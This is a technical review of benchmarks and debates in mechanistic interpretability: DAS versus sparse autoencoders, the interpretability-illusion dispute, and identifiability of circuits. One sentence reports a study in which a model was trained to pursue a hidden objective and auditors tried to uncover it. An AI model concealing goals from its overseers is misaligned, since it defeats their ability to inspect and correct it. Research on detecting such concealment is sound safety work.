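Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four other ways of choosing features. Three train a mask to select from a fixed set: the raw dimensions of the activation vector, its principal components, or the features of publicly available sparse autoencoders. The fourth swaps the whole vector. The table gives average accuracy over layers for Llama, in per cent, with the best layer in brackets.

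| Variable | DAS | Raw dimensions | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, colour questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position, ARC easy | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Answer, ARC easy | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Carried digit | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
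| Country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |

DAS did best overall, as expected, since it is the only method that learns its features from the high-level algorithm. The sparse autoencoder features did no better overall than the raw dimensions, which scored higher in all 16 averages for Llama and Gemma, though sometimes by only one point. The features scored one point higher in three of the 16 best-layer comparisons, all for Gemma.

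Here, a selection of ordinary dimensions isolated a variable at least as well as the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed as an alternative to polysemantic neurons. DAS outperformed the raw dimensions in most cases, so directions that cut across neurons do seem useful, but the features that the sparse autoencoders learned without labels were not the right ones for these variables.

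Swapping the whole vector at a late enough layer can score 100% for the answer, because it copies the answer along with everything else. A high score at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that a method has isolated the variable. No method did well on the carried digit. Gemma's scores were at chance, and Llama's were only slightly encouraging. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use such a variable, or may store it in a non-linear form.

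### The BlackboxNLP competition

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop, which had begun with questions from linguistics, used MIB as the basis of a shared task, an open competition on common data. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that four teams entered ten methods, eight for finding circuits and two for finding variables.

The circuit entries mostly improved on existing methods. Mondorf and colleagues combined the scores from three kinds of attribution patching and a learned mask. This raised the performance ratio for GPT-2 on the indirect object task to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for MIB's best method overall and 2.30 for exact patching.

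Nikankin and colleagues noticed that a connection's estimated effect could be positive in some samples of the data and negative in others. They dropped such connections and improved how they assembled the rest into a circuit. They achieved a higher performance ratio than the best overall method in seven of the nine cases they entered. Their circuit–model distances were also among the lowest, except on Llama's colour questions, where their distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for basic attribution patching. The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output. Their method worked well for GPT-2, but its distance for Qwen on the same task was 0.57.

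No entry was best on both measures, and most of the distances were already too close to zero to improve much. Arad and colleagues did not compare running times.

The gains on variables were larger. Hirlimann and colleagues added non-linear functions to DAS during training, which raised average accuracy for Llama from 75% to 84% on continents and from 58% to 70% on countries. The change did not help with the carried digit. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model does not contain, and compare this with the old problem of probes that memorise.

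MIB's leaderboard remains open, but a shared benchmark had not yet changed how most researchers evaluated their work. In the abstract of *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, published in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2026, Mueller and colleagues still wrote that most studies used ad hoc evaluations.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Mueller and colleagues note that their result for sparse autoencoders agrees with AxBench, another 2025 benchmark. Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford built AxBench to test how well methods detect a concept in a model's activations and steer the model to write about it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept was among the best methods.

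In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether probes built on sparse autoencoder features outperform ordinary probes. They used 113 classification datasets and focused on conditions in which ordinary probes might struggle, such as scarce data, mislabelled examples, rare categories, and test data unlike the training data. Features that already correspond to concepts should help most in these conditions. The feature-based probes won on some datasets, but when the researchers chose the most promising method for each dataset in advance, adding these probes to the candidates brought no consistent improvement. The features also seemed good at exposing faulty labels and misleading patterns in the data, but simpler methods gave similar results.

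In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. A single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training data, and a probe on about 20 features fitted it but did worse on unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but did not call them useless. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and Kantamneni's, so the two are not fully independent.

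Peng, Movva and colleagues replied to such findings in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), arguing that sparse autoencoders are useful when nobody knows what to look for. In all these tests, the researcher already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples of it, so a supervised method should win.

The same objection applies to MIB, where every variable comes from an algorithm already written down. Mueller and colleagues make a related point in their survey using Othello-GPT, where a supervised search for black and white discs missed the simpler description, "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found that description with a linear probe, so the example shows why discovery matters but not that sparse autoencoders are good at it.

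Some direct evidence supports sparse autoencoders. The survey cites Marks and colleagues, who found that ablating sparse autoencoder features was significantly more effective than ablating neurons. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. Those three also had access to the training data, which the fourth did not, so their success cannot be attributed entirely to the features.

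In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that researchers should check their progress on practical tasks that stand in for real safety problems, and should use whichever method works best. Shlegeris had given similar advice when Redwood's team left the field. Practical tasks have a clear measure of success, and researchers working on them have to compare interpretability methods with other approaches.

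Mueller and colleagues instead designed MIB to find out which methods are best at locating mechanisms in general, "regardless of downstream application". In AxBench, prompting was the best way to steer the models, but it reveals nothing about how they work inside, so someone might want to test methods both for practical use and for locating mechanisms.

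## Does passing an intervention test identify the mechanism? (2023–2026)

In MIB, a method scores well if swapping activations along the directions it finds changes the model's answers in the way an algorithm predicts. In November 2023, three researchers from the circuits tradition reported that such a swap can succeed by activating a normally inactive pathway in the model. By 2025, others had matched one network to several different algorithms, each with a perfect score.

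### Patching along a direction the model does not use

A patch along a direction works only if activations along that direction differ between the two inputs and changing them affects the output. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) pointed out that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts of a layer's activity.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and later layers read only the second. On real inputs, the first neuron is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for the other, while the second is always 0. The first neuron is disconnected, because nothing reads it, and the second is dormant, because it never varies. The layer therefore doesn't help the model tell the two kinds of input apart.

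Now take (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and patch along the diagonal a = (1, 1)/√2 with the formula that DAS uses:

h′ = (−1, 0) + (a · (1, 0) − a · (−1, 0)) a = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch has turned a difference in the first neuron into activity in the second. Patching either neuron alone, or both together, has no such effect:

| What the researcher patches | Activations afterwards | What later layers read |
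|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (1, 0) | 0, as before |
| Second neuron | (−1, 0) | 0, as before |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | 0, as before |
| Diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

No real input produces (0, 1), but if a 1 in the second neuron happens to push the model towards the source's answer, the patch looks like a success. DAS may well find the diagonal, because it searches for any direction that produces the predicted answers.

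Feed-forward networks have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each network has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activity affect nothing later in the model.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the indirect object task. In Redwood's account, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use this signal to attend to the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the signal in the neurons of layer 8's feed-forward network, which Redwood's team had found to contribute little. They found another in the residual stream just after that layer. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch should make the model prefer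 the wrong name. Their main measure was

reduction = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before it)

A value above 100% means that the model, on average, scores the wrong name higher than the right one. They also split each direction into a connected part, which later components can read, and a disconnected part, which they cannot. For the residual stream, they counted the part that the name movers' queries can read as connected.

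| What they patched | Reduction (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward neurons | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the neurons | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Its connected part only | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Its disconnected part only | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its connected part only | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Its disconnected part only | 13.9 | 0.4 |

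The direction in the neurons behaves like the diagonal in the example. It has a sizeable effect, but patching all the neurons at once makes the model slightly more confident in the right answer, and removing the direction's disconnected part eliminates most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward network's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the trained network had learned to store the signal there.

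They expect the problem to be common. Whenever an early component sends a signal to a later one through the residual stream, the feed-forward networks in between also receive it, whether or not they use it. The signal will appear in their neurons, partly in the disconnected dimensions, and some other direction in those neurons can always write the signal back to the stream.

The same geometry is relevant to fact editing. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, intervening on a single direction in the neurons closely approximated a ROME edit. When Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's disconnected part, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. ROME can therefore write a new fact through a pathway that was not used to recall the old one, which would explain why Hase and colleagues saw edits succeed in layers where causal tracing found little effect. Makelov and colleagues do not consider this a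 flaw in ROME, since an edit is meant to change the model. However, ROME's edits generalised best at layer 18, slightly below where their evidence starts.

### The reply from the causal abstraction side

In January 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the Stanford group behind DAS, responded with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They rejected the word "illusion" and called the results discoveries about distributed representations. Inputs make a layer's activations vary in certain directions, and those directions need not avoid the ones that later weights ignore. Even a good direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part.

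They made the point with a toy network from the original paper. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the number. Patching it from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives hidden values of (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5 (2 × 2 + 1). Makelov and colleagues call the third unit's direction faithful and the other one illusory.

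Wu and colleagues then removed the disconnected part of the faithful direction (0, 0, 1), leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

This result depends on Wu and colleagues keeping the remainder at its reduced length. They note that Makelov's code rescales it to length 1 and say that this would increase the loss, but rescaling gives an output of 5, so the loss disappears. Their criticism of the test still holds, but for a different reason. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful direction. Either way, the test cannot identify the faithful direction in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where a feed-forward network can write in 768 directions instead of one.

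Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from real models was weak. The direction in the neurons flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, and they regarded this as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the experiment, they got similar scores, about 4% for the neurons and 70% for the residual stream. They distrusted the other measure, the reduction in logit difference, because it can be large even when the model's behaviour doesn't change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the remaining probability, the logit difference halves but the model still gives the right answer.

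Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several components often share a signal, and three that each remove half of the original logit difference would together flip the answer. Another result in Wu and colleagues' reply supports this point. When they applied DAS to single attention heads in layer 8, every head scored about 0%, including the two that Redwood's team had identified as carrying the signal. Those heads matter only in combination with others, so a score near zero for one component is poor evidence that it does nothing.

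The reply is more convincing on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model output "Rome". A trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer would do the same, and there is little reason to expect the direction to work for other facts.

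Both sides made concessions. Makelov and colleagues admit that there is no settled definition of the true explanation, and that their labels for the toy network are artificial, because rotating its hidden layer makes the illusory direction play the role of the faithful one. They also accept that the feed-forward network might contain two real representations of the signal that cancel out. In the two-neuron example, activations would vary equally along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and later layers would read only the difference between the two, so a patch along one diagonal stops them from cancelling. They find this less plausible because it would have to happen in every feed-forward network between the heads that send a signal and those that receive it.

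Wu and colleagues agree that the phenomenon will be common. They accept that interchange intervention accuracy has limitations, welcome other measures, and credit the original paper with deepening their understanding of DAS. Atticus Geiger, who co-authored the reply, also co-authored the version of the original paper that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published at the machine learning conference ICLR. That version attributes the problem to "naïve approaches" to patching subspaces and adds that the effect seems strongest when a method overfits a small dataset.

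### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to separate an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. In their general version, a reversible map φ converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, the researcher replaces some of them with coordinates from another input, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into activations. The definition of causal abstraction sets no limit on how complicated φ can be.

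They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place.
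5. The network solves the task.

This is roughly because, by the second assumption, each activation vector identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated φ can compute the values of the algorithm's variables and store them in the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates usually form a combination that no real input would produce. φ⁻¹ can send that combination to any activation vector, and by the third assumption at least one such vector makes the network give the required answer, so the map carries out the algorithm and the network only has to produce an output.

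Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are mild. They show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly every output.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They first tested the Stanford group's network that compares two pairs of items. With a rotation, the match to the expected algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. With a non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where those results were stored. The most complex map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights. One algorithm, which copies the first item,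 stayed at about 50% with every map. They suspect that their map was too small for it.

The second experiment used the indirect object task and Pythia, a family of open language models. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving something is the first or the second one introduced. Before any training, non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size, including the two smallest (31 and 70 million parameters), which never learn the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, begins to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm to this model nearly perfectly throughout the model's training. A rotation came close to a perfect match only at the end, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

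These networks cannot do the task, which violates the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiments cover a case that the proof does not. The results leave little doubt that a high score with a flexible map can be uninformative about what a model has learned.

### The old objection to powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang found in 2019 that a probe with a large hidden layer could learn arbitrary labels from ELMo's activations. Sutter and colleagues compare their own result to this finding, and Tiago Pimentel, who supervised their work, took part in the earlier debate about probing. In both cases, activations that still identify the input contain everything a powerful enough probe or map needs to compute the answer.

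The problem is in one respect worse for interventions than for probes. A probe that memorises its labels doesn't change the model's behaviour, because it only reads activations. An alignment map also writes to activations, so if it learns the task, it can make the model produce the right answers. The experiment then appears to give causal evidence for a mechanism that the researcher supplied.

To deal with probe complexity, researchers proposed using control tasks, measuring description length, and reporting accuracy alongside complexity. Sutter and colleagues think the probing debate never settled how complex a probe should be, and they offer no general rule for alignment maps either. CausalGym had already applied control tasks to DAS, which failed them fairly badly even with a linear map. The non-linear version of DAS that did well in the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition needs such controls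 even more.

### Several explanations of one small network

Ambiguity also has sources other than complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation of a network small enough to search exhaustively. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely.

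Circuits researchers usually look for a part of the network that reproduces the full network's behaviour, and then interpret that part. A circuit's error is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the full network. The causal abstraction approach starts with an algorithm and searches the network for its variables. The algorithm's score is its interchange intervention accuracy.

As an illustration, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated its circuits and all the sets of neurons that might hold an algorithm's variables. Many circuits had zero error, and each of these had several valid interpretations as a sequence of logic gates. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly under intervention, each at more than one location.

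A still smaller network, built by hand, shows how one neuron can have two interpretations. Let the inputs be a and b, and let

p = a + b, q = max(0, a + b − 1), output = p − 2q

| Inputs | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At least two interpretations fit every row of the table. In one, p counts as true when it is at least 1. Then p computes "a or b", q computes "a and b", and the output is true when p is true and q is false. In another, p counts as true only when it is exactly 1, so p computes XOR and the output copies it.

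A patch can distinguish the two interpretations. If p is set to 2, its value on the input (1, 1), while the network processes (0, 0), the output is 2. If any value above zero counts as true, this output agrees with the first interpretation and contradicts the second. Interventions therefore rule out some explanations that ordinary inputs cannot. However, Méloux and colleagues found that they do not rule out enough to identify the mechanism, even when an explanation scores perfectly and its variables are confined to sets of neurons.

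XOR is an easy test to pass because it has only four inputs, which give 16 ordered pairs for a swap. A task with more inputs would give a false algorithm more chances to fail, though a larger network would offer more places to look for one. Some of the circuits may reflect redundancy in the network, which the completeness criterion in Redwood's indirect object study can detect. But redundancy cannot explain why a single circuit has several interpretations.

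### Circuits as statistical estimates

Researchers cannot enumerate the circuits of a language model, so they estimate how much each component matters from a sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a study of attribution patching with integrated gradients, treats this as an ordinary problem in statistics. Each component e has a true average importance over all the prompts that represent the behaviour. The researcher computes an estimate Ŝ(e) from a sample and then selects a circuit:

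C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ)

A is the selection procedure and Λ is its settings, such as how many connections to keep. The circuit therefore depends on the prompts, the corrupted inputs and the settings as well as the model.

Suppose a head's true importance is 0.10, the cut-off is 0.08, and the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 (invented figures). With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, and the head is included in the circuit only about two times in three, so two careful researchers could easily publish different circuits for the same model. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.005, and the head is almost always included. Even with more data, researchers must still choose a cut-off and a kind of corrupted input, and Miller and colleagues had already found that such choices can change a circuit's faithfulness score considerably.

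*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* observes that papers on circuit discovery seldom report uncertainty estimates or check whether their results are stable. One simple way to do so is to repeat the search on resampled prompts and report how often each connection appears. Nikankin's team did something similar in the BlackboxNLP competition by dropping connections with inconsistent estimates.

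Neuroscience has faced a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites the work on the subspace illusion, identifiability and variance alongside a 2022 *Nature* paper by Marek and colleagues. That paper found that reproducible studies linking brain measurements to behaviour need thousands of participants.

### How to narrow the choice

The simplest response to the theorem is to restrict the map. The proof does not apply to linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues recommend them where there is reason to think that the model encodes the variable linearly. They also cite growing evidence that some variables are encoded nonlinearly, including work on recurrent networks co-written by Geiger and Potts. The Pythia results seem to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot support that intuition with an argument, and even a rotation sometimes scored higher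 than the model's own accuracy. Linearity also does not prevent the subspace illusion, which needs only a single direction. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend also restricting patches to the residual stream, because everything the model does at a given position must pass through it and a patch there is less likely to activate a second pathway.

Testing on new inputs catches a different kind of error. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names instead of the order in which they appeared. This is strong evidence against that map, and it suggests that many published tests are too easy, because they draw training and test examples from the same small vocabulary. But the misleading direction in GPT-2's feed-forward neurons passed such a test when Makelov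 and colleagues evaluated it with names, objects, places and sentence templates absent from its training data, so a pathway that the model never uses can respond consistently to new inputs.

Comparing methods would have exposed that direction, since patching all the neurons contradicts the result of patching along it. Makelov and colleagues also supported the direction they trust by calculating, without DAS, which direction in the residual stream most changes where the name movers attend. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. They then confirmed that the S-inhibition heads write to the DAS direction. Méloux and colleagues point to a proposal that explanations should satisfy several complementary criteria. But agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share assumptions. Both the choice of name movers and the expectation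 that layer 8's feed-forward network does little came from Redwood's circuit, so an error in that circuit could undermine every check.

Some researchers accept that one behaviour can have several valid explanations. Wu and colleagues say the toy network can be described as copying its input in two different ways, since x = x − x + x. Philosophers of science have long defended using different explanations for different purposes, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the purpose and the level of detail fixed, so their explanations conflict. They suggest that a researcher could still settle for any explanation that lets her predict or control the network's behaviour. Whether that is enough depends on how she plans to use it. In the hand-built XOR network, for example, either interpretation of p predicts the answer to every input, but only one predicts what happens when she changes p.
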